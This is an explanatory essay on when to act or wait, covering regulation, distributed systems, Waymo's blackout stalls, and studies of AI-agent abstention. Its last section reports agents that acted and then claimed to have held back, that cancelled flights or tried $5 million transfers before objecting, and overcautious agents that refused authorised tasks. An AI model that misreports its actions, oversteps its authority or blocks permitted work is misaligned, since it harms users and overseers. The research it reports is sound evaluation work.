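New technologies make this harder because the chances to learn and to change course tend to come at different times. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now known as *Collingridge's dilemma*, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, governments can change it cheaply but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, firms have built factories around the technology, people depend on it, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

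In the bypass example, removing the road might cost 20 in the first year, when nobody knows how many drivers will use it, but 80 once that is clear. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct cheaply and quickly if they prove wrong. The aim is then to keep down the cost of a mistake rather than to predict harm. But somebody must still make the correction, so a reversible decision, like a deferred one, can fail if there is no one to decide.

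Leaded petrol shows what can happen when a postponed decision is not made. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for banning it. The committee warned that wider use might create new dangers and urged the government to continue the research. The government did not, and for decades scientists paid by the industry did most of the research. Refiners and carmakers meanwhile came to rely on lead, and it stayed legal in fuel for ordinary American cars until 1996.

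The dilemma explains part of this, since a ban would have been much easier in 1926. But several doctors had warned of lead poisoning from the start, so ignorance was not the only obstacle. The committee's decision to wait kept a ban legally possible but left companies free to sell the fuel. Every year of sales made a ban harder to introduce and added exposure that no later ban could undo.

### Putting a price on both errors

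Officials who must choose between acting and waiting seldom have figures for both kinds of mistake, but drug regulators can make rough estimates from health statistics. Approving a drug that does not work may expose patients to side effects for no benefit, while rejecting or delaying one that works leaves patients without treatment. In a conventional trial, the statistical threshold gives an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would minimise the total expected harm to patients from both errors.

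They assumed even odds that a drug works. They set the harm of a wrongful approval at 0.07 per patient for every drug, based on American data about the adverse effects of medical treatment. They measured the harm of a wrongful rejection by the severity of the disease. To calculate severity, they added deaths to years lived with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition is, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it.

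Montazerhodjat and Lo's model also counts the harm of waiting for more evidence. If the drug is useless, a larger trial exposes more people to it. If it works, each extra person per group delays it for everyone with the disease, and they counted that delay as 0.004% of the harm of rejecting the drug outright. The delay from a trial with 1,000 people in each of its two groups therefore does 4% as much harm as rejection. They looked for the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm.

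| Disease | Severity | Best number of patients per group | Best limit on the chance of passing an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

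For 20 of the 25 diseases studied, the best threshold was looser than 2.5%, and for the other five it was stricter. The best trial for pancreatic cancer was less than half the size of the one for prostate cancer, because dying patients lose more while researchers collect evidence. A later version of the study, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, so the main conclusion held.

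The exact limits are less reliable. Raising the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% raises the best limit from 27.9% to 51.2%. Montazerhodjat and Lo report this as a reason to use better information about each drug. Two experts with slightly different hunches could also recommend very different limits. If half of candidate drugs worked, about 22% of those that passed at the 27.9% limit would be ineffective. If only one in five worked, more than half of those that passed at the same limit would be ineffective, though the method would then recommend a stricter one. A looser limit might itself reduce the share of candidates that work by encouraging companies to test weaker drugs.

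The averages also combine patients with very different prognoses. Prostate cancer gets a low severity score because many men live with it for years, but a drug for men in its final stage would deserve a threshold closer to the one for pancreatic cancer. The model also treats both errors as final. In practice, a company can run another trial after a rejection and a regulator can withdraw a bad drug, although patients may die before either happens.

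The FDA is less rigid than the comparison with 2.5% suggests. No law or regulation sets such a threshold, and the agency has approved some drugs with a false positive rate of one in ten, according to a discussion of another proposal in The Cancer Letter. In January 2026 the agency went further in a draft for public comment, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. Under the draft, a trial's criteria for success might take into account the harm of approving an ineffective drug and of not approving an effective one.

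Such a calculation may also protect regulators from their own incentives. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a free-market commentary that praised the study, argues that the FDA has reason to delay because it suffers more for approving a bad drug than for holding back a good one. This incentive is plausible, but the study cannot show that it explains the FDA's thresholds, and it would not explain why the usual threshold is too loose for prostate cancer.

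### Does putting off AI make institutions less safe?

The harm from delay is much harder to estimate when attackers are changing their methods. In *The Deferral Trap*, David Mussington (2026) argues that institutions increase their exposure to cyberattacks by putting off the use of AI. Mussington is a former senior official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and teaches at the University of Maryland. The Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology, a non-profit think tank where he is a fellow, published the paper in April 2026 but takes no positions on policy, so the argument is his own.

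Mussington accepts that AI systems can be opaque and dangerous, but he disputes the assumption that an institution can wait without its situation getting worse. According to a summary in SC Media's *The deferral trap*, delay adds to the risk in three ways: attackers adopt new tools while defenders deliberate, the defenders' staff gain no experience with AI, and the institution has no say in standards that others are writing. An institution that waits in order to adopt AI responsibly can become less able to do so.

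His evidence consists mainly of four cases. In Volt Typhoon, hackers linked to China gained positions inside American infrastructure networks from which they could later cause disruption. In Salt Typhoon, hackers penetrated communications systems, including some used for lawful wiretaps. In the third case, hackers linked to Iran attacked industrial control systems that were exposed to the internet. The fourth is Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic found that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *The Harness Gap* (Mussington, 2026), a follow-up paper, reports that the model produced working exploits 181 times on one test involving the Firefox browser, compared with twice for its predecessor.

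These cases are good evidence that the threat is serious and that attackers' tools can improve very fast. They are much weaker evidence that adopting AI would have protected the victims, because they do not compare institutions that adopted it with similar ones that waited. SC Media's summary gives no such figures either. Calling the costs of delay "compounding" also implies something about how fast they grow. In the bypass example, if delay costs a steady 10 a year, it is worth waiting up to three years for the answer. If the yearly cost doubles, from 10 to 20 to 40, the limit is two years. To know how long it could wait, a utility would need some estimate of that growth, which the four cases do not provide.

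A defender of caution can also point out that an operator can improve security without AI, for example by taking a control system off the internet or replacing weak passwords. A new AI system may need access to sensitive networks, which gives attackers another target. Waiting may therefore reduce the operator's exposure to attack if the operator uses the time to fix existing weaknesses.

Mussington's strongest reply is that staff learn to supervise AI mainly by working with it, whereas Arrow and Fisher's case for waiting depends on knowledge arriving whether or not anyone acts. He is probably right about skills such as spotting a system's mistakes, but less so about which products fail, because a cautious institution can learn that from others' experience. Staff would also learn a good deal from a trial on old records or an isolated copy of the network, without putting the real system at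 risk.

The two sides may disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Mussington wants human approval of consequential actions, records that survive a system failure, and conclusions that staff can trace to their sources. Under his own conditions, an institution without these safeguards has a reason to wait, provided somebody is building them. If nobody is, and there is no date for revisiting the question, his criticism is hard to answer even without better figures.

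Anthropic deliberately delayed wider access to Mythos Preview, giving it to selected partners so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The value of that head start depended on how quickly the partners repaired their software. In *The Harness Gap*, Mussington argues that attackers can already do much of the same work with freely available models, which would shorten the head start. The value of a pause in AI development would also depend on what people did with the time.

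## Machines that stop and wait for a person

Engineers often build machines to pause in uncertain situations and wait for a person to respond. Whether pausing is cautious depends on what the stopped machine blocks and how soon the person responds.

### Two kinds of requirement

In a 1977 paper on proving programs correct, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement for a system. A *safety property* means that something bad never happens, such as a lift moving with its doors open. A *liveness property* means that something good eventually happens, such as a lift arriving for anyone who presses the button.

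Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the distinction between safety and liveness properties precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). A system breaks a safety property at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the breach. A liveness property can still be satisfied however long the system has run, just as a lift that has not come for an hour may still come. Alpern and Schneider also proved that any requirement on how a system runs is a safety property combined with a liveness property.

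A machine that never acts satisfies every safety property of the form "never take action X", because it could only break such a rule by acting. A permanently parked robotaxi never runs a red light, speeds or drives into a pedestrian. It also never carries a passenger, but only a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually, would rule that out.

This reasoning covers the machine's actions but leaves out what happens around it. "Never be in the way of an ambulance" is also a safety property, and a parked car can violate it. If designers list only harmful actions, stopping will therefore look safer than it is.

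A different weakness of liveness properties is that nobody can ever prove a breach. If a council promises to decide "eventually", an applicant who has waited ten years cannot show that it has broken the promise. An eight-week deadline turns the promise into a safety property, because an applicant still waiting after eight weeks can point to the date the council missed.

### Why agreement may never come

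Several machines often have to agree before any of them can act, for instance on which one holds the master copy of a bank's records. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no fixed procedure can guarantee agreement if even one machine may fail and messages may be arbitrarily late.

In a slightly simplified version of their problem, each machine starts with a vote of 0 or 1. All must settle on the same value, and if they all start with the same vote, they must settle on that one. Every message to a working machine eventually arrives, but there is no limit on how long it takes. One machine may stop without warning, and the others cannot distinguish a stopped machine from a slow one. The proof has three steps.

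1. *The result can be open at the start.* Line up the possible starting votes from all 0s to all 1s, changing one machine's vote at a time. If every starting point had a fixed result, two neighbours in the line would have different results, although they differ in only one machine's vote. Now let that machine fail before it sends anything. The others have the same information in both cases, so they must reach the same result in both. At least one of the two starting points can therefore go either way.
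2. *An open result can stay open.* Take the message that has waited longest, and suppose that its delivery would always settle the result. Then there must be a point where delivering it now leads to 0, but delivering one other message first leads to 1. If the two messages go to different machines, their order makes no difference to where the system ends up. If they go to the same machine, that machine could fall silent before telling anyone which came first, and the others would have to decide without knowing. Either way the order cannot have settled the result. So it is always possible to deliver the oldest message, perhaps after some others, and leave the result open.
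3. *Repeat the second step forever.* Every message arrives, but the machines never decide.

This endless run can happen even if no machine fails. It is enough that one might have failed, because the others must then be able to continue without it.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of agreement, but it does not make endless indecision likely, since the delays would have to fall in exactly the wrong order every time. Michael Ben-Or had already shown in 1983 that machines that toss coins at the right moments can eventually agree with probability 1. The theorem also does not show that committees must stall, because a committee can usually see who has left the room.

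### Timeouts and rival leaders

Most working systems use a *timeout*. If the leading machine has sent nothing for, say, ten seconds, the others treat it as failed and choose a new leader. Like tacit approval, this gives silence a meaning that may be wrong. A broken cable may have cut the old leader off from the other machines while it still runs normally and takes instructions. Two machines then act as leader, which engineers call *split brain*. If each approves withdrawals from the same bank account, a customer can spend the money twice.

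Something similar happened in October 2018 at GitHub, a site where programmers store code. According to the company, maintenance work cut off its main data centre on the US east coast for 43 seconds. Software automatically made databases on the west coast the primary ones, but the eastern databases had recorded some changes that had not yet reached the west. Each coast now held data the other lacked, and GitHub ran a degraded service for just over 24 hours while engineers repaired the damage.

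A longer timeout would have avoided that switch, but it would also have prolonged the outage whenever a leader really failed. Systems usually guard against rival leaders by requiring a majority of machines both to choose a leader and to approve each change. In a group of five, an old leader that can reach only one other machine may still act as leader, but it cannot get the three approvals needed to make a change.

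The majority must be of all five machines, not just of those that respond. If a broken cable split them into groups of three and two, and each group counted only the machines it could reach, both would have a majority. Requiring a majority of the full membership is the stricter of the two quorum rules that American commissions use, and it has the same drawback here. If three of the five machines fail, the remaining two can do nothing.

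### When a stop is harmless

A *fail-safe* design goes to a supposedly harmless state, usually a stop, when something goes wrong. On a train with air brakes, pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. Stopping works well here because signals keep the next train from running into the stopped one. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so it needs a *fail-operational* design, which keeps working after a fault. That is why it carries several flight computers.

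Some machines need both a fail-safe shutdown and fail-operational systems, which keep working after a fault. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed. But the fuel kept producing heat, so the shutdown was of limited use without fail-operational cooling.

A car is a difficult case because it can stop almost anywhere, and where it stops matters a lot. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable, stopped state that an automated car should reach when it cannot continue a trip. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to that definition. In his view, a car that just pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in the lower class of automation that still relies on a person to take over.

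Requiring every stopped car to clear the road would also be a mistake. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts a crash in October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The car stopped, then dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

A stop is harmless if the machine endangers nobody where it stands and someone restarts it before anyone needs the space or the service. The number of machines that stop together also matters. Drivers can steer round one stalled car, but "if you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," the engineer Philip Koopman says in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

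### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running a large fleet of driverless taxis there, which it had designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car would first send a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, and wait for a reply.

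Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo first claimed its figures on stopped cars were confidential, and still disclosed little at a regulator's conference on 9 January. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the main numbers in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Two weeks after that, the city set out its own records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). These sources give the following timeline.

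| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable trouble, by its account |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own premises have lost power, and emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
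| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher asking Waymo to move that car is still on hold |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
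| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the Commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Somebody had to fetch the car in the remaining 64 or so. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives that number as at least 63. SFCTA also refers to "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars.

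Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself. Dispatchers had also called the hotline five times in June 2025 without getting an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo cautioned that not all the stops in its figures were at dark signals, and that some were probably due to congestion, other people's erratic driving or an ordinary wait behind another vehicle. It also said that, without an expert review of each stop, it could not always tell whether the car had needed help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published days after the blackout, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark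 signal, most of those crossings would have been made without one.

The city also conceded that its staff had kept records to run emergency services, not to study robotaxis, and that it could not fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. It acknowledged that the large majority of that day's emergency calls had nothing to do with Waymo. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. It thought 42 was a serious undercount because busy staff had not stopped to write reports. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport.

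The surge in requests is a good explanation for the evening, but it doesn't explain the car that blocked firefighters at 2:20 p.m., nearly three hours earlier. Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, because cars that had stopped taking passengers still had to find somewhere to park or return to a depot, perhaps through more dark junctions.

Smith, writing soon after the blackout, speculated about other causes, such as a mobile network failure or cars rejecting remote workers' suggestions. He also noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others, which can produce the circular waiting that Coffman and colleagues described. Waymo's account best supports another of his suggestions, that the company was not equipped to manage more requests than its staff could answer.

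### How a queue runs away

Waymo has not published how many people were answering requests or how long each answer took, but a simple model shows how delays can grow so quickly. In the model, one reviewer takes an average of five minutes per request and so can handle 12 an hour. If an average of *λ* requests arrive each hour, the average time from arrival to answer is 1/(12 − *λ*) hours.

| Requests an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from arrival to answer |
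|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 7 minutes |
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours |
| 12 or more | 100% | No stable average, because the queue keeps growing |

When requests rise from 6 an hour to 11, the work less than doubles, but the average delay becomes six times as long. Requests come in bunches, and a reviewer cannot use quiet minutes to handle requests that haven't arrived yet. At 6 an hour she has enough spare time to clear a bunch quickly, but at 11 the next one usually arrives before she has finished. At 15 an hour, the queue grows by about three requests every hour for as long as that rate lasts.

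The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. Handling times vary randomly around five minutes, with most requests handled quickly and a few taking very long. It also assumes that a single reviewer answers requests in order and never tires, and that nobody gives up waiting. The averages apply only once the queue has settled.

Several reviewers sharing a queue can answer requests much faster than one reviewer working alone. If ten reviewers share a queue that receives 110 requests an hour, each is as busy as the lone reviewer with 11, but the average time to an answer is about 9 minutes instead of an hour. While one reviewer deals with a long case, the others continue answering requests.

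A blackout also breaks the assumption that requests are independent, because hundreds of signals fail and many cars send the same request at about the same time. Suppose the ten reviewers, who can handle 120 requests an hour, normally get 60, and a blackout sends them 240 an hour for one hour. At the end of that hour 120 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another hour for an answer. Even if requests immediately fall back to 60 an hour, the backlog takes two more hours to clear. Such a backlog may partly explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after 6 p.m., though people may also have taken a while to complain.

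Delayed answers can also create new requests. A car waiting at a junction holds up others, which may then send requests of their own. If every two requests lead to one more, six original requests an hour become 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, for a total of 12. A reviewer who seemed to have half her time free at six an hour can no longer keep up. Smith warned of this kind of spiral, and of systems that treat each car separately when the car blocking the rest needs an answer first.

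The same arithmetic applies to any machine that waits for a person's approval, including an AI agent that asks before it acts. Having a person check each decision protects people only if that person has time to do it.

### Fewer questions, faster answers

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of what it called "an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages. Its main remedy was to have the cars request confirmation less often. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which tells every car there why the signals are dark, and they get an alert when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. One person can answer a question once instead of hundreds of people answering it. But if somebody marks the wrong area, or the new instructions have a flaw, many cars will make the same mistake at once.

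Waymo told the Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new Commission rules. At a city hearing in March 2026, it apologised for the disruption and said it had trained more hotline staff and now ranked problems by urgency. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not disclose how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it had for each car or when it would increase capacity.

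California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use the state's roads, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. It had started drafting them in 2024, so they were not simply a response to the blackout. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that companies must respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency zone, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

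The 30-second rule, which has applied to the emergency telephone line since 1 July, would have ended the long holds. But it does not limit how long a car waits for an answer from a remote worker, and a car can stay stopped after someone answers the phone. The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, not to how long the cars take to leave.

Companies must also now report each "immobilization" to the DMV, but the definition covers only cars that somebody had to retrieve or drive. By Waymo's figures, more than 1,500 of the 1,593 stops in the blackout would not count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The Utilities Commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but the companies claim the data are confidential. The city has asked the commission to reject that claim.

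The most useful change may be to the DMV's powers. Until April its only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit, which it seldom did. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a smaller operating area. On 17 November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The company linked that order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026), so the order was not a late penalty for the blackout.

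The Utilities Commission has moved more slowly on emergencies. In February the city asked it to make disaster planning an early priority and to require companies to test their plans with local agencies. In August the Commission approved a large expansion of Waymo's service, including to Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). A proposed ruling from September, *Track 1A Decision* (CPUC, 2026), covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, airports and similar matters, but has no section on emergency planning.

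State legislators went further with a law that the governor signed on 30 September. It requires companies to tell local authorities at once about a fleetwide failure that may obstruct traffic or emergency crews, and to send technicians to cars they cannot recover remotely, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* lists a fine of up to $10,000 if a car blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician. These provisions do not take effect until July 2028.

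An early draft of the law required one remote worker for every three cars, and an analysis by the California Legislature records a change to one for every five. Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that such a ratio ignores how often cars request help. The queue model supports this, because delay depends on the number of requests and the time each one takes, not on the number of cars. But staffing for the average number of requests would be just as mistaken, because the problems arise when requests surge.

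The final law requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, and its official summary mentions no ratio. That capacity would help if the network were the bottleneck, but according to Waymo, the delay in December 2025 was in getting answers from people.

### One flight plan stops two computers

The cars in San Francisco drove separately but all depended on the same group of people. British air traffic control had the opposite problem on 28 August 2023, when the same flight plan stopped both a main computer and its backup. The account below follows the final report of an independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, published in November 2024, and the operator's own investigation.

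The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Its route included two points with the same code, DVL, one at Devil's Lake in North Dakota and one at Deauville in Normandy. When the software at NATS, the company that runs Britain's air traffic control, looked for the part of the route that crossed British airspace, it picked the wrong DVL, so the aircraft appeared to leave the country before entering it.

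The designers had built the software to stop rather than risk sending bad data to controllers, so it stopped. The backup took over, tried the same plan and stopped too. This took less than 20 seconds. The system had handled more than 15 million plans before this one.

An identical backup computer protects well against a broken part. If each computer has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one day in 10,000. But the backup does not protect against a flaw in the software they share, because whatever stops the first computer will also stop the second.

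Controllers kept the aircraft safely apart throughout. They had about four hours of stored flight data, so the stop did little harm at first. When the automatic system stayed down, staff had to enter flight plans by hand at about 60 an hour, a small fraction of the normal flow, and NATS restricted the number of flights. More than 700,000 passengers faced cancellations or delays.

Much of the lost time was spent waiting for people. It was a public holiday, and the engineer on call was at home. Problems verifying login details prevented a remote repair, and the engineer took about an hour and a half to reach the site. A full restart did not help. Nobody asked the software's manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure, by which time the stored data had run out.

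NATS later changed the software so that this kind of plan would no longer stop it. A more general remedy would be for a program to set aside any plan it cannot read, alert a person and continue with the rest. A controller would then have had one flight to sort out by hand. The designers had some reason to be cautious, though. When a program encounters something impossible, it cannot always determine whether the plan or its own code is at fault. If the code is at fault, the program may process the next plan wrongly too.

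## When an AI agent should act, ask or stop

The software at NATS could either process a flight plan or stop. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system, can also ask someone what to do. Asking and refusing are both forms of *abstention*, an explicit choice not to act. Whether asking is better than acting depends on how likely the agent is to be right, how bad a mistake would be, and whether anyone replies.

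### The price of an unanswered question

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Suppose an agent incurs a penalty of 1 for a wrong action, none for a right one, and *d* for asking a person. If it has a probability *p* of being right, its average penalty for acting is 1 − *p*. It should act only if that is less than *d*, which means *p* must be above 1 − *d*. If *d* is 0.1, the agent should be more than 90% sure before it acts. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) generalises the rule so that the penalty for declining can vary from case to case.

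The agent does not need to know *p* exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where abstaining has a cost of 0.2, so a probability of 0.88 leads to the same choice as 0.96 because both are above 0.8. But an overconfident agent will act too often. If it estimates a 95% chance of being right but is right only 70% of the time, acting has an average cost of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for asking.

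Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to asking. If people ignore half of the agent's questions, the penalty is still 0.1 for an answered question but 0.6 for an ignored one, because the task stays undone while the agent waits. The average penalty for asking is then (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35, and the threshold for acting falls from 90% to 65%.

| Questions ignored | Average cost of asking | Act if the chance of being right is above |
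|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 90% |
| A quarter | 0.225 | 77.5% |
| Half | 0.35 | 65% |
| Three-quarters | 0.475 | 52.5% |
| All | 0.60 | 40% |

An organisation that ignores its agent's questions therefore gives the agent a reason to act on weaker evidence. In the last row, the agent should act even when it is probably wrong.

This effect is much smaller when a mistake would be very serious. Suppose the agent might delete the only copy of a database, which is ten times as bad as the error above, while delay does no more harm than before. All the harms of asking are then a tenth as large relative to the error. The threshold is 99% if people always answer and still 96.5% if they ignore half of the questions.

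The agent could also drop the task at once and say so. Suppose this counts as a loss of 0.5, slightly less than the loss from waiting for a reply that never comes. If people ignore a share *u* of the agent's questions, asking has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.5*u*, which is more than 0.5 once *u* is above 80%. An agent whose supervisors are this unresponsive should act if it is more than 50% sure and otherwise report that it cannot continue.

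Doing work that will be needed whatever the answer may reduce the loss from an ignored question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents must choose the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver in time, but the person who set the task has not stated the deadline. An agent can ask, search a packet of documents for the deadline, or start extracting the suppliers' quotes and calculating the full costs, which it has to do anyway. In some versions the person is always available, and in others only a quarter of the time. In the example above, if work of this kind cut the loss from an ignored question from 0.6 to 0.3, the average loss from asking would be 0.2 and the threshold would go back up to 80%.

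The calculation also treats each question separately. But an agent that asks more often can make everyone wait longer for an answer, as the queue of confirmation requests during the San Francisco blackout showed.

### Being right and being allowed

Chow's rule deals with doubt about whether an action is correct. An agent may be 99% sure that a manager would approve a payment, but that confidence does not give it the authority to pay. Without authority, it can only ask or stop. With the figures above, it should ask unless people ignore more than 80% of its questions, in which case it should stop. It should treat an unanswered request as consent only if someone with the authority to do so has already made a rule that silence counts as approval.

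Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, distinguish three reasons for an agent to pause:

- Information is missing, as when a user says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much. The agent should ask for exactly those details.
- The agent cannot confirm something it needs to know, such as whether its last payment went through. It should make one limited check, then hand over to a person if that does not settle the matter.
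- Nobody has approved a step that would create a commitment or have a large impact. The agent should prepare everything, state what it is about to do, and wait for explicit approval.

More evidence can remove the first two obstacles but not the third. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian therefore want organisations to specify which actions need approval, instead of relying on a model to infer them from the wording of a request.

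### Agents that act before they object

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models recognise when to hold back, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated computer systems. In one version of each task, the agent should do the job. The other version differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or a contradictory record, and the agent should refuse or ask. A model passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random, regardless of content, would pass at most 25% of pairs on average.

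Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on pairs, 59.5%, practically level with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back on 65.4% of the others, while Opus completed 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. Multiplying Gemini's two rates gives 59%, almost exactly its score on pairs, as one would expect if the ability to do a task were unrelated to the ability to notice when not to. Across all the models, Liu and colleagues found that the two abilities were close to independent, with a slight tendency for models that were better at one to be worse at the other.

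They also sorted the runs in which the agent should have held back by what it did and what it told the user.

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back but did not say so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without objecting | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

In the second row, the agent has done no damage, but it has stalled the task without giving the user a result or asking a question, so the user may not realise that the task needs their input.

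The outcome in the last row is rare but worse than the others. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left a real traveller with no ticket. In another task, three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

An agent following Chow's rule would demand more certainty before an action it could not undo. The models in this test did not, since in cases where they should have held back, they refused about as often when the task would change something (63%) as when it only called for a report (62%). In the tasks where the warning sign appeared only once work had begun, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the sign, so the problem was not mainly a lack of information.

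Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model and used language models to write the tasks and judge the replies. Three human reviewers rated between 94% and 98% of a sample of the tasks as well designed, so bad tasks are unlikely to explain most of the failures. A more important limitation for the silence problem is that the test ends and counts as a success when the agent asks for clarification, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done if no answer came.

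Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better, but greater general ability doesn't guarantee that. Between generations, Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back by 13 and 22 percentage points, respectively. GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

### Refusing what the user has authorised

Telling an agent to be careful can also make it useless. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server maintenance. In 120 of them, the agent lacked information or approval it needed, so it should have paused. In the other 24, the user had supplied it.

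They compared agents with no special instructions, agents whose instructions told them when to pause, and agents with an external checkpoint. The checkpoint is software that intercepts an action before it takes effect. It checks that the required details are present and that the system is in the expected state, and uses a separate model to judge whether the user has approved the action. The first figure in each cell below is the share of hazardous tasks in which the agent paused or the checkpoint blocked it. The second is the share of authorised tasks the agent completed.

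| Model | No special instructions | Written instructions | External checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |

With written instructions, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The same instructions improved GPT-5.4-mini on both measures. An organisation that relies on written instructions therefore has to test how they affect the model it uses.

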